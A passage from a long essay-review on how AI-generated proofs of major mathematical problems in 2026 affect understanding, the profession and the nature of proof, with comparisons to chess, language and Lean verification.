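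A language model that has learned from the whole literature is well placed to find more connections like this. People might otherwise have missed them for decades, which is a good reason to call the results a gift. But mathematicians wrote the papers that the model combines, so it is less clear who the giver is. Buckmaster's suspicion about his Codex drafts is a stronger version of the same point.

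Some readers think the AI systems do more than recombine existing ideas. Sahai (2026), in *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, says that the systems he has worked with are producing "beautiful new ideas" and doing far more than quickly carrying out arguments a strong researcher would already understand. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, sees "tremendous ideas" in OpenAI's October papers, though he also says that they are atrociously written and that some are wrong.

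The Jacobian counterexample is less rewarding. Andrew Blumberg, one of the mathematicians behind the First Proof tests of AI, compared it to a tablet that Moses brings down from the mountain that reads "Cancer can be cured." Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* quotes him as saying that you want to learn something from an answer. The mathematician Stephen Smale had put the conjecture on a list of important problems because he hoped that a solution would explain more than the problem itself, which the polynomials don't do yet.

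Some machine proofs contain new ideas, but it is doubtful that others do, and a reader can't always tell in advance which are which. Daniel Litt noticed this difficulty in February, when AI systems solved most of the ten First Proof problems. He could usually pick out the main ideas and obstacles in the human solutions, whose authors often invented useful objects and terms. Bessis reports that Litt often found the main ideas in the AI solutions completely unclear.

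### When somebody solves a landmark

Benzon pairs Ngô's remarks with some that Tao made to the economist Tyler Cowen. Tao said that answers now arrive without understanding. Open problems used to be landmarks, and people learned techniques while working towards them.

Fermat's Last Theorem is the usual example. It states that *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers if *n* is greater than 2. In 1847 Gabriel Lamé announced a proof in which he used complex numbers to factorise the left side. He had assumed that these more general numbers split into primes in only one way, as ordinary whole numbers do. That can go wrong. If you allow all numbers of the form *a* + *b*√−5, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers, then

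$$
6=2\times3=(1+\sqrt{-5})(1-\sqrt{-5}),
$$

and none of these four factors splits any further. Ernst Kummer had a way to repair much of the damage, using what he called ideal numbers. Their descendants, known simply as ideals, are now basic tools in algebra. Hardly anyone needed Fermat's theorem itself for anything. It was valuable because people got stuck on it.

Tao's remarks support Benzon's claim about difficulty, because if the answer comes first, all the work of understanding it is still to come. But the remarks also count against calling the answer a gift. Once a problem is solved, it no longer guides mathematicians, and the techniques they would have developed while working on it may never appear. Scholze, in a passage that Bessis quotes, says that it is impossible to find the right definitions by pure thought, and that you need problems on which progress requires a new concept.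 If an AI system solves those problems first, mathematicians lose some of their chances to discover that a concept is missing.

Juhász replies that most solved problems lead to deeper questions, and that this will now happen faster. If reaching a goal does harm, he says, one has to wonder how important the goal was. That is a good answer for problems whose solutions people need, but it works less well for something like Fermat's theorem, where the attempt was worth more than the answer. Mathematicians can't get the same benefit from attempting a problem if they can look up the solution.

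The supply of landmarks also matters, and Calegari is reassuring about it. The October papers barely touched the central problems of the Langlands programme. He writes that even solving all of those problems would not finish number theory, just as the periodic table did not finish chemistry.

Benzon's best reply to Tao is probably that the technique is often inside the proof. A machine proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1840 that took Lamé's route would have had to get round the failure of unique factorisation, and a careful reader could have found the technique it used and applied it elsewhere. In the Riemann proof, the chain of theta lifts that stands in for differentiation is a technique of this kind. Specialists could describe it within days, though they still have to learn how to use it. But someone who invents a technique after years of failure also knows which simpler ideas don't work,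 and a finished proof rarely contains that information.

In *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) criticises the "excessive emphasis" on automated problem-solving but would like AI tools to help sustain the mathematical community and its understanding.

### Does an unreadable proof count as a proof?

Some critics object to an earlier step in the argument, where Ngô and Benzon call the machine's output a proof. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, hold that mathematicians must be able to understand a proof's ideas and pass them on. They argue that mathematicians value proofs because a proof gives them a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's testimony. In practice mathematicians borrow results from fields they don't know, but in principle each of them could check the argument alone.

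Many mathematicians still treat the formal proof as the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede suggest that the flood of AI-written formal proofs may lead mathematicians to rethink that. If they want proofs to give them understanding, the formal proof is the wrong ideal.

The words "in principle" weaken the part about testimony. A patient person could verify any single step of the Riemann proof by hand, but no one could live long enough to verify them all. Few people could personally check every result behind a long modern proof in prose, either. Alpöge's code is checkable enough, but it isn't intelligible, and De Toffoli and Duede are right that this lack of intelligibility is a serious failure.

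Mathematicians have had trouble understanding and checking computer-assisted proofs before. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used 1,200 hours of computing time to prove that four colours are enough for any map. "Knowledge Collapse", an essay in Boston Review, cites the British mathematician Frank Bonsall's complaint that nobody can achieve personal understanding if part of the argument is "hidden away in a box". In 1998 Thomas Hales proved Kepler's conjecture about stacking spheres with the help of more than 100,000 lines of code, and the exhausted referees gave up after years of trying to verify the proof. Mathematicians came to accept both theorems. In those cases, though, people had written the argument around the calculations and could explain it, whereas with the Riemann hypothesis nearly all of the argument was hidden.

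The Princeton number theorist Peter Sarnak says in Xinhua's *Acclaimed mathematician stresses human understanding of math in AI era* (2026) that the Riemann hypothesis has been "verified". He won't call it proven, because for him a theorem is something that people can understand, explain and "put in a lecture". By that test, the hypothesis can become a theorem gradually, and Thorne's lecture in Cambridge three days after the interview appeared was a start.

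Benzon can give up the word "proof" without weakening his argument much. Someone who thinks Alpöge's code is only a verified certificate can still agree with Ngô that it is data and that people may be able to turn it into a proof. Giving up the word may even help Benzon, since nobody expects data to come with an explanation. But it also leaves less to celebrate when a result is announced.

### Gifts and companies

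"Knowledge Collapse" appeared in June, before most of the year's big results. Its author, a number theorist, describes mathematics itself as a "gift economy". Mathematicians give each other reasons, in the form of proofs, diagrams or definitions, which count as mathematics only if they are freely available. People do the work because they like it. The Belgian mathematician Pierre Deligne said he chose his career when he learned that one could earn a living by playing.

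The author argues that AI companies treat mathematics as the purest form of reasoning and want to mechanize it on the way to a general intelligence they can sell. Human understanding, in this view, has no commercial value for them. In January the firm Handshake AI invited members of the author's department to help train a model for about ten hours a week, at $185 to $400 an hour. The author calls this a textbook case of alienated labour, because the results belong entirely to the company that pays for them, and the experts presumably never learn which company that is.

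The title comes from a model by Daron Acemoglu and other economists, in which relying heavily on AI agents for specific problems can eventually destroy all human knowledge. The essay's author thinks a collapse of mathematical publishing is a more immediate risk, since referees can't check large numbers of plausible machine-written papers.

The later results pass this criticism's test of being freely available, since OpenAI put its October papers in a public repository and anyone can download the Riemann proof. The companies' motives don't affect the mathematics either, because a theorem released to impress investors is as useful as one a professor proved for fun. That is the best reply to the essay, and it applies to everything the companies have already published.

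It doesn't cover what they publish next. In a gift economy, recipients can give something back and eventually produce the same kind of thing themselves, but mathematicians outside OpenAI can't use the model that wrote the October papers. Sarnak told Xinhua that he fears a time when companies decide what is a theorem because only they have the machines, and he wonders whether they will start selling theorems. Mathematicians who had come to depend on the releases would then have little to bargain with.

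The author also doubts that the Riemann hypothesis has practical value. Computers had already confirmed it far beyond any accuracy that commerce needs, so a proof would make no difference to encryption, for example. Mathematicians wanted a proof to learn why the hypothesis is true. Gowers's "no-coincidence principle" is that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. If learning the reason was the whole point, mathematicians still lack most of what the essay calls a gift.

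### Juhász's case for public knowledge

Juhász gives the strongest defence of AI results as a public good. He published it on 24 October, before the Riemann proof, in answer to unnamed mathematicians who want to ban AI from mathematics or reserve certain problems for people. He writes that the public would be appalled if cancer researchers could find a cure within weeks by using AI but refused to use it because they valued the experiments and the understanding they gained from them.

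Juhász then asks why the public should pay people to work on these problems if solving them has no public value. If it does have value, he argues, excluding AI delays the benefit. He thinks the problems are important and mentions that cancer research already uses partial differential equations and topological data analysis. He compares his opponents to a coachman who responds to the first cars by saying that the real purpose of travel was always to enjoy the scenery.

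In the lecture *Math 2.0*, Tao asked how comfortable people would be with a cancer treatment that AI had produced, with a formal certificate of correctness and a successful phase 3 trial, if no human understood how it was found. Critics answered that a patient with stage 4 cancer would welcome it, according to Hullman's *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (2026). They are surely right about the patient, since a treatment works whether or not the doctor understands it.

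Blumberg's tablet is different, because reading that a cure exists doesn't make anyone better. Whether Juhász's analogy holds for a theorem depends on whether the theorem is more like the treatment or the tablet, and that varies among this year's results.

| Result | What you can do with it without understanding the proof |
| --- | --- |
| Riemann hypothesis | remove the assumption from every theorem that relied on it |
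| Unique Games Conjecture | stop looking for a fast method that guarantees more than 87.8 per cent on Max Cut, assuming that NP-hard problems have no fast methods |
| Jacobian counterexample | stop trying to prove the conjecture for three or more variables |
| Navier-Stokes blowup | very little, since engineers and weather forecasters carry on as before |

The Riemann hypothesis result is most like the treatment, although the people it directly helps are other number theorists. Two of the others mainly save people from wasted effort. Any practical benefit from the Navier-Stokes result has to wait until people understand it.

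Juhász recognises this limit. His argument assumes that the AI system produces a checkable, human-readable proof whose techniques people can study and generalise. Four weeks later, Alpöge released the Riemann proof without a paper. Juhász's case against banning AI still holds, because an unreadable proof of a true theorem is better for the public than no proof, unless it puts people off looking for a readable one. But his reasons for expecting the public to gain understanding apply fully only once someone has explained the proof.

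Benzon's argument is stronger when he treats mathematics as an art. He suggests that a human proof can keep its value as a human achievement, as handmade goods did after factories appeared, and that people can also enjoy studying AI results.

### Data that nobody has time to study

Rikab Gambhir, a theoretical physicist, describes the October release as 700 obscure, barely readable facts that might be true and that nobody can understand. Gambhir (2026), in *Why are we even doing all this?*, compares it with the library that Jorge Luis Borges imagined in 1941. Borges's library has every possible book of 410 pages, with 40 lines to a page, about 80 characters to a line and 25 different symbols. That makes

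$$
25^{410\times40\times80}=25^{1{,}312{,}000}
$$

books, a number with more than 1.8 million digits. Every proof short enough to fit is on a shelf somewhere, along with every subtly wrong version of it, and the librarians can't find any of them.

This is fair as satire, but OpenAI's collection is much better than Borges's. Each paper is about a question somebody had asked, and Lean has checked the main theorems of roughly 250 papers. A specialist knows which paper to open first but lacks time.

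Tycho Brahe spent decades recording the positions of the planets, and after his death Johannes Kepler needed about four more years to work out that Mars moves in an ellipse. Tycho's observations were a gift to Kepler, and absorbing them was slow and difficult, as Benzon expects it to be with the AI results. But making sense of the observations required someone like Kepler, who had the training and had been appointed by the emperor to do the work.

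Proofs last at least as well as tables of planets, so the ideas in a paper from the October release will still be there if nobody reads it until 2040. But an open problem stops being a landmark on the day its solution is announced. The losses therefore come early and most of the benefits late, and they fall on different people. Users of a theorem can benefit at once, but most of the understanding will go to people who come later. Those who had been working on the problem lose it immediately, and some of them are grieving. Steven Strogatz of Cornell told Thompson that he feels exhilarated on some days and discombobulated on others, and that he had cried while talking to a reporter.

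That makes the number of future readers important. Sahai expects that everyone in research mathematics will soon feel unable to keep up, as many of his fellow students did before they gave up hope of a career in it. He thinks the subject will need many more mathematicians. Ranade (2026), in *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem*, worries about where they will come from. A student had recently told her that they didn't feel like making any effort at all now that the models can do everything with a prompt.

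## Proof, chess and language in the second half of the essay

The second half of Benzon's essay is about what kind of activity mathematics is. It contains a history of proof, a comparison of chess with natural language, the claim that mathematics shares features with both, and a closing passage on language's ability to refer to itself. Benzon had worked out most of this before the mathocalypse, in his February 2026 essay for 3 Quarks Daily and in posts on New Savanna.

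### From Euclid to proof checkers

Around 300 BC Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes. If you multiply together all the primes on any list and add 1, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so its prime factors are all missing from the list. With 2, 3 and 5 you get 31, a new prime. With the first six primes you get 30,031, which isn't prime, but its factors 59 and 509 are both new primes. Anyone who follows this proof knows both that the theorem is true and why it is true.

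Euclid was not always so careful. The first proposition in his *Elements* builds an equilateral triangle on a line segment. He draws a circle around each end, with the segment as radius, and uses a point where the circles cross. Nothing in his assumptions guarantees that the circles cross. If the segment runs from (0, 0) to (1, 0), the crossing points are (1/2, ±√3/2), and √3/2 is irrational. In a plane containing only points with rational coordinates, the circles would have no point in common. Readers generally accepted the step because they could see it in the diagram.

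In 1899 David Hilbert published axioms for geometry that closed such gaps. He reportedly said that the proofs should still work if you replaced points, lines and planes with tables, chairs and beer mugs. If a proof doesn't depend on what its words mean, a machine can check it, so in principle people could now be certain that a theorem was true without understanding why. This rarely happened in practice because, as De Toffoli and Duede (2026) explain in *After Math*, nobody could produce an enormously complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas that made the theorem true.

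Mathematicians have sometimes understood a result before anyone had fully proved it. In 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained about one of Thurston's theorems, a major insight with incomplete proofs, and warned that such work could become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration". Bessis thinks the theorem he announced on his last slide became a small roadblock of this kind, because claiming the result removed anyone else's incentive to write it up.

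Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 by supposing that some map needs five colours and considering the smallest one. They showed that it must contain at least one of 1,834 configurations. A computer then checked that each of these would lead to a smaller map that also needs five colours, which is a contradiction. People could follow the strategy but not all the cases. Cook (2026), in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*, adds that the proof checker Coq confirmed the theorem in 2005. He writes that everyone is satisfied that the theorem is true, but that nobody has found a proof that shows why four colours are enough.

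Until very recently, formal proofs were rare because writing them was "excruciatingly tedious", as Cook writes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026). By November 2026 the company Axiom (2026) had Lean versions of the Weil conjectures and Faltings' theorem, two landmarks of twentieth-century mathematics. The day after OpenAI's Navier-Stokes announcement, the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed that people now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in an explainable way. Buckmaster had held back a result because Lean hadn't verified it yet.

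Gamburd's *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof came with 616,000 lines of Lean. Gamburd objects that OpenAI delivered a certificate without an explanation people can follow, and wants mathematicians to refuse a certificate alone. Weatherall and Wolfson go further in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, arguing that a proof can have value as knowledge without being formalizable, and that being formalizable doesn't guarantee such value. Euclid's triangle argument, for example, is valuable despite having a gap.

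### The small world of chess

AI researchers have paired chess with mathematics since the 1950s. *Knowledge Collapse* notes that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon predicted that computers would match people at both within a decade. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, about three decades later than they had predicted. In New Savanna's *Computation, Chess, and Language in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which introduces a working paper built around his February essay, Benzon gives two reasons for the early interest in chess. People thought chess showed human reasoning at its best, and it also happened to suit computers.

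Chess suits computers because of what Benzon calls its "geometric footprint", the part of the physical world on which an activity depends. He sets out the idea in *AI, Chess, and Language 1* (New Savanna, 2024). The footprint of chess is a 64-square board and 32 pieces, with exact rules for how each piece moves. (Benzon counts seven types of piece, but there are six.) If a stopping rule ends games that go nowhere, the number of possible games is finite, and you can arrange them as a tree. The starting position is the root, each legal move is a branch, and each complete game is a path from the root to a tip.

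Benzon counts 24 first moves for White, and therefore 576 positions after Black's reply. Both numbers are too high. Each of the eight pawns can advance one or two squares, and each of the two knights can jump to two squares, so White has

$$
8\times2+2\times2=20
$$

first moves. Black also has 20, which makes 400 positions. The argument survives, because it needs only a tree that is finite but far too large to list. After two moves each there are already 197,281 possible sequences. In 1950 the engineer Claude Shannon estimated the total by allowing about 1,000 possibilities for each pair of moves and 40 pairs in a typical game:

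$$
(10^3)^{40}=10^{120}.
$$

Benzon uses this figure too. Chess has a definite answer because its game tree is finite. You could mark every finished game as a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, then work backwards, marking each earlier position with the best result available to the player whose turn it is. The mark on the starting position would be the result of perfect play by both sides. In 2007, researchers did enough of this for checkers to show that perfect play ends in a draw. Nobody has done it for chess, so Benzon's 2024 remark that people consider chess solved is right only in the looser sense that machines beat every human player.

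Language has a much larger footprint, because its words refer to the whole physical world. Benzon calls this footprint complex and poorly defined, and he sees no firm line in language between the basic rules and what people build on them. In chess, a bishop that moves like a knight clearly breaks a rule. Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but makes no sense, and people still argue about which rule it breaks, if any.

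Benzon also writes that the set of possible texts is not enumerable, which is wrong in the mathematical sense. You can list every string of letters by length, in alphabetical order within each length, and every text will eventually appear. But nobody has a rule that picks out the strings that make sense, and that is enough to support Benzon's contrast with chess.

### Programs that people specify and models that they train

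The December essay also distinguishes between programs that somebody specified from outside and models whose workings nobody specified. A chess engine like Deep Blue, which is of the first kind, looks several moves ahead and scores each position it reaches, for instance by counting 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight and 9 for a queen. It is programmed to assume that each side will choose the move that suits it best. If the engine makes a strange move, a programmer can trace the scores behind it. With a large language model, people write the training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well. Nobody chooses the value of each number or decides what it should do.

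This difference doesn't separate chess from language, since the newer chess engines, as Benzon noted in 2024, use neural networks and are as opaque as language models. The working paper better explains which method suits which task, drawing on a 1975 paper by Miriam Yevick about identifying objects by sight. Yevick showed that working step by step with symbols is most efficient for geometrically simple objects, while a neural network is more efficient for complex ones. Benzon concludes that intelligence needs both methods to cope with a complicated world using limited resources. He had Claude write one of the working paper's articles on this theme after several days of conversation.

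Cook misses the difference when he says that OpenAI's proof isn't entirely unlike the four-colour proof, since in both cases machines did what people told them. Appel and Haken told their computer how to check each configuration, and people can read their program to find out what it did. OpenAI's staff assigned the problem and passed insights between groups of agents, but they didn't specify how a vortex could collapse. No program written by them contains the idea behind the proof, so people have to recover it from the output.

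### Where mathematics resembles each of them

In the outline of the December essay, Benzon says that mathematics has aspects of "chess and computation". He apparently meant "chess and language", since he has just contrasted the two.

Benzon could accept nearly all of Landsman and Singh's account in *Is mathematics a game?*, which draws a clear correspondence between chess and formal mathematics. The axioms correspond to the starting position, the rules of inference to the legal moves, and a theorem to a position you can reach. Like a chess position, a formal statement treated only as a string of symbols is neither true nor false. But Landsman and Singh think this formal game is just one of a "motley of language games" that make up mathematics. Others connect the axioms with the physical world, which is why mathematics is useful as well as rigorous.

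A puzzle about an actual chessboard shows both aspects. You remove two diagonally opposite corners and try to cover the remaining 62 squares with dominoes, each of which covers two neighbouring squares. You could treat this like chess and search through the possible placements. There are a great many of them, since the full board has 12,988,816 complete coverings, and you learn little from a failed attempt that helps with the next. Or you can notice that the missing corners have the same colour. That leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, while every domino covers one of each, so no covering exists.

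Colour plays no part in the rules for placing dominoes, so somebody had to think of describing the board that way. The description works for every even-sized board. A search of the standard board would give the same answer, but it wouldn't help with a board of another size.

AI systems now combine the two in a loop. A language model proposes a step, Lean accepts or rejects it, and the model uses the error message to try again. Suppose the task is to show that for every whole number *n* there is a prime greater than *n*. The model might go about it like this, where *n*! is the product of the numbers from 1 to *n*:

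| Round | The model's proposal | Lean's result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | use *n*! + 1 as the prime | error: there is no proof that *n*! + 1 is prime |
| 2 | use the smallest factor of *n*! + 1 that is greater than 1, and call it *p* | accepts that *p* is prime; still needs *p* > *n* |
| 3 | if *p* were at most *n*, it would divide *n*! and therefore also 1, which is impossible | accepts; nothing left to prove |

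The mistake in the first round is a common misreading of Euclid's proof, that n! + 1 is always prime. It looks true because 1! + 1, 2! + 1 and 3! + 1 are 2, 3 and 7, which are all prime, but 4! + 1 is 25. Lean reports only that the step lacks a proof, without giving 25 as a counterexample, so the model has to work out whether to repair the step or abandon it.

de Moura gave Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code this same theorem, with a definition of primes but without Lean's library. It came back with a complete proof that Lean verified, and explained the structure in English. A slide in de Moura's talk has the title "Theorem Proving Is a Game", with Buzzard's compliment that Lean is his "favorite computer game". Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used the loop for training. Rao, in *The Curiously Playable Universe*, describes how it learned by trying to prove or disprove millions of problems,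 and each attempt either passed the check or didn't. A chess program gets a similarly clean signal from winning and losing.

The division of labour between language models and proof assistants closely follows Benzon's contrast. According to *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), most language models don't keep an explicit, machine-checkable record of a proof's state, whereas proof assistants do. A model can therefore propose anything that language can express, while a proof assistant such as Lean accepts only steps its rules allow. A person still has to check that the formal statement means what it should, which falls on the language side of Benzon's contrast.

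Benzon's 2024 post also argues that a player who knows a larger and more interesting part of the chess tree beats one who knows less, so engines that beat everyone must have explored parts that no person has. The conclusion is surely true, but it doesn't explain why engines win, since even two beginners can easily reach a position that nobody has seen before. Engines win because they judge such positions better.

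AI proofs seem to take routes that people don't. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared the earlier results that AI and human proofs cite. The citations in different AI runs were nearly twice as similar to each other as to those in human proofs, and a gap between AI and human proofs was more likely for propositions with more complex proofs. The models tended to build up from basic tools where a person would cite a later, established theorem. This might help a beginner, who needs to know less, but an expert loses the familiar theorems that make a long proof easy to survey.

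A tree is also too simple a picture of mathematics. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) use a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join several points. Deriving "*B*" from "*A*" and "if *A*, then *B*" joins three statements at once, and many routes can lead to the same theorem. They expect only "small ribbons" of this network to suit human understanding. Chess players can ignore most of their tree because it contains bad moves, whereas most of the hypergraph is correct mathematics that nobody would want to read, and the rules of proof don't distinguish the parts worth visiting.

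### Language about language

The December essay closes with the ability of language to refer to itself. Benzon explained in earlier writings why this matters to him. The linguist Roman Jakobson called this ability the metalingual function, and people use it when they ask "What did you say?" David Hays developed the idea into a theory of how abstract words get their meaning, which Benzon describes in *Narrative and Abstraction* (New Savanna, 2013).

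You can't point at charity the way you can point at a sparrow, so Hays defined it with a tiny story in which someone does something nice for someone else without thought of reward. The word refers to the whole pattern, and any event that fits it is an act of charity. "Reward" is abstract too, since an apple, a kiss and a vacation in Bermuda have no physical feature in common that makes them rewards. It needs its own definition, which becomes part of the definition of charity. In 1990 Benzon and Hays listed this method, metalingual definition, as one of four ways of forming abstract concepts, along with metaphor, theorization and model building.

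Benzon tried this on a language model in *Exploring metalingual definition with ChatGPT* (New Savanna, 2023). He asked ChatGPT to define "nation", picked the word "culture" from its answer, asked for a definition of that, and continued through "beliefs" and "evidence" to "observation". The last definition mentions sight, hearing and touch, so the chain reached the bodily senses after five definitions. A few days later he gave ChatGPT the definitions and asked for the words. It recovered "culture", "beliefs", "evidence" and "observation", but for "nation" it answered "community" and then "ethnic group". The test was informal and used an early chatbot, but it does show how much can be done by moving from words to other words.

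Mathematical definitions also form chains, but stricter ones. A prime is a number greater than 1 that only 1 and itself divide, division is defined using multiplication, multiplication using addition, and addition using counting up by one. A dictionary may define "large" as "big" and "big" as "large", but Lean doesn't allow such circles, so a patient reader can always trace a definition back to its starting point. In this way a proof in Lean is easier to absorb than a difficult book in ordinary language, although tracing the definitions doesn't explain why anyone made them.

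Mathematics can also refer to itself. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to turn statements into numbers. As a toy version, let 1 stand for the symbol "0" and 2 for "=". The statement 0 = 0 then has the symbols 1, 2, 1, and you can store them as exponents of the first three primes:

$$
2^1\times3^2\times5^1=90.
$$

Factorising 90 recovers the statement. A full code turns a claim about proofs into a claim about numbers, which arithmetic can express. Gödel used this to build a statement that amounts to "this statement has no proof in this system". If the system is consistent, the statement has no proof in it and is therefore true.

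Chess players have to use language to discuss a game, because no arrangement of pieces makes a statement about chess. Mathematicians can discuss mathematics partly within mathematics itself. Breitner's checker, which comes with a formal proof of its own reliability, is a practical example. Benzon's closing theme therefore marks a real difference between mathematics and chess, and in this respect mathematics resembles language.

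### Whether mathematics can be solved as chess was

Buckmaster called the Navier-Stokes proof "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". Machines can't solve mathematics in the strict sense in which checkers has been solved, though the comparison suggests they might. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) explains the limit, which comes from the work of Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in the 1930s. In a fixed formal system, a program can check all possible proofs one by one and will eventually find a proof of any statement that has one. If neither the statement nor its opposite has a proof, the search never ends, and no general method can tell you in advance that this will happen.

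This is little comfort to mathematicians who fear for their jobs. The limit applies to any fixed procedure, and nobody has shown that people are exempt from it. The search for a proof of at most a million lines is finite, as chess is, and most of what mathematicians have proved would fit within that length. An AI system that was better than people at finding those proofs could threaten their jobs without being able to settle every question.

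De Toffoli and Duede object to the comparison for another reason. They consider the suggestion that mathematicians should just keep playing, as chess and Go players did. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes the aim of a game, which is to win, from the purpose of playing it; nobody plays Twister mainly to win, for example. De Toffoli and Duede see some truth in this, but think mathematicians shouldn't have to fall back on it, because mathematics isn't a game. Anyone who believes that AI has solved mathematics has to assume that AI really solved a problem and that mathematics is only about solving problems, and they reject both assumptions.

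Writing on 12 September, four days after the announcement, they compare OpenAI's answer to the "42" that the computer Deep Thought gives in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. They accept that the Lean proof is an important contribution but argue that a solution must also be intelligible, quoting the Clay Mathematics Institute's explanation of why proof matters: "Because a proof gives not only certitude, but also understanding." Lei and Ren have since made much of the proof intelligible to specialists, so by this standard the problem was on its way to being solved by November, partly through human work. That supports Benzon's account of slow absorption, but it also weakens the objection, which loses force with each good explanation of the proof.

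Their other objection, that mathematicians also develop concepts, ask questions and connect distant subjects, holds up longer. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using roots can solve equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then developed a theory explaining which equations have such formulas. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* observes that mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's framework transformed algebra. A list of solved problems would credit Abel but miss most of what Galois did. But it isn't clear that AI systems are bad at this kind of work. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes finding good conjectures and definitions as at least as important as proving things, and says there are no concrete proposals yet for testing AI systems on this.

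In *On chess and mathematics* (August 2026), Häggström worries more about employment than about definitions. A mathematician and Swedish national master, he thinks chess is in excellent condition after nearly 30 years of superhuman machines. Fans still want to watch Hikaru Nakamura's face when Magnus Carlsen sacrifices a pawn, and hardly anyone follows games between engines. For Häggström, the human element is the whole point of chess. But society mostly pays for mathematics because it is useful, and people crossing a bridge don't care whether a human proved the theorems behind it.

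In the late 1990s a teammate urged Häggström to work harder at chess. He replied that chess and mathematics gave him similar pleasure, but only mathematics paid a salary. He writes that the number of players who earn a decent income from prizes and appearance fees is often said to be in the double digits. If mathematics survives only as chess has, it could be lively and still employ very few people.

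Benzon suggests that human proofs might keep their value as handmade goods do. The small audience for proofs is a serious problem for this suggestion. Many amateurs can enjoy a chess grandmaster's sacrifice, but Häggström points out that often only specialists in one subfield can appreciate a beautiful new proof. He compares mathematics to opera, which already struggles to justify its subsidies.

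His argument seems to treat customers' needs too hastily. Cook suggests formally verifying security policies or the maximum liability under a smart contract. A buyer might want only the certificate, but somebody has to know what has been proved. In September, an engineer who missed the external force in OpenAI's result would have drawn the wrong conclusion about fluids with no such force. Mathematicians also emphasize understanding when they apply for funding. According to Boston Review, the word "understand" appears in the abstracts of nine out of ten of this year's proposals to the US National Science Foundation from the essay author's department. Häggström would probably reply that taxpayers tolerate such proposals because mathematics as a whole is so useful, and that machines may soon explain theorems as well as prove them.

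He discusses a post by Fernando Borretti, who considers whether mathematicians could direct AI systems, teach their results or organise them, and finds no convincing reason why machines wouldn't become better at those tasks too. Forecasts of where AI will stop have often proved wrong. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* (2026) reports that Litt put the models at about the level of a contest problem in January, and that this was obsolete by May. But people can still understand a proof even if a machine explains it better, just as they can still learn chess even though engines beat them. De Toffoli and Duede's claim that nobody has solved mathematics is therefore compatible with Häggström's claim that few people will earn a living from it.

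Chess also offers the best available evidence on whether people can absorb what machines discover. Engines found new opening ideas, grandmasters studied them, and weaker players copied the grandmasters. Benzon hopes for something similar in mathematics. Absorbing new ideas was easier in chess because a player can quickly test whether they work.

Correspondence chess fared worse. Players have days or weeks for each move and may consult engines, because a ban could not be enforced. In the 2022 world championship final, 17 players had 136 games to play. One player died, and his ten opponents in unfinished games received wins. The other 126 games were all draws, so those ten shared the title. Mathematical research is more like correspondence chess than over-the-board tournament chess, since researchers can take as long as they like and use any tool they can get.

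Häggström also regrets a smaller change. Opponents used to sit down together after a tournament game and work out where it had turned, but many now check the engine's analysis and go home.

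## How AI proofs are being turned into human understanding

A chess player can use an engine's verdict without taking part in the joint analysis, but a mathematician who wants to reuse an idea from an AI proof has to find the idea first. Benzon expects that to be slow and difficult. By December 2026, people had tried proving results again themselves, picking out the main ideas of long proofs, questioning language models about the text and drawing pictures. Matrix multiplication is the best example, because outsiders explained OpenAI's October theorem several times before OpenAI settled the rest of the problem in November.

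### What the exponent means

A matrix is a table of numbers. To multiply two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns, you combine every row of the first with every column of the second. That gives *n*² entries, and each takes *n* multiplications, so the usual method uses *n*³ multiplications in total.

In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The entries can themselves be matrices, so you can cut each large matrix into four blocks, apply Strassen's method to the blocks and use it again for each of the seven smaller multiplications. Doubling the matrix size *n* then multiplies the work by about 7. Since 7 is about 2^2.81, the method takes roughly *n*^2.81 steps.

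The number of steps needed to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices grows roughly as a power of *n*. The exponent of matrix multiplication, *ω*, is the smallest power that methods can get arbitrarily close to. It can't be less than 2, because every method has to write down the *n*² entries of the answer, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2, according to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

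| Exponent | Where it comes from | Extra work when *n* doubles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | the usual method | 8 times |
| 2.81 | Strassen, 1969 | 7 times |
| 2.3712 | the record in August 2026 | 5.17 times |
| 2.25 | OpenAI, October 2026 | 4.76 times |
| 2 | what many researchers expected | 4 times |

The August record improved on the previous one by less than 0.0002. OpenAI got below 2.258 on 24 September and reached 9/4 in a paper dated 2 October, which was part of the 6 October release.

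### Five weeks of new proofs

OpenAI's October proof showed that fast methods exist without constructing one. It used the asymptotic spectrum, Strassen's 1980s framework for comparing computations of this kind. Sixteen days after the proof's release, *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) reduced it to five ingredients and four rules for combining them. The paper also extended the proof from complex numbers to every field, meaning every number system in which you can add, subtract, multiply and divide.

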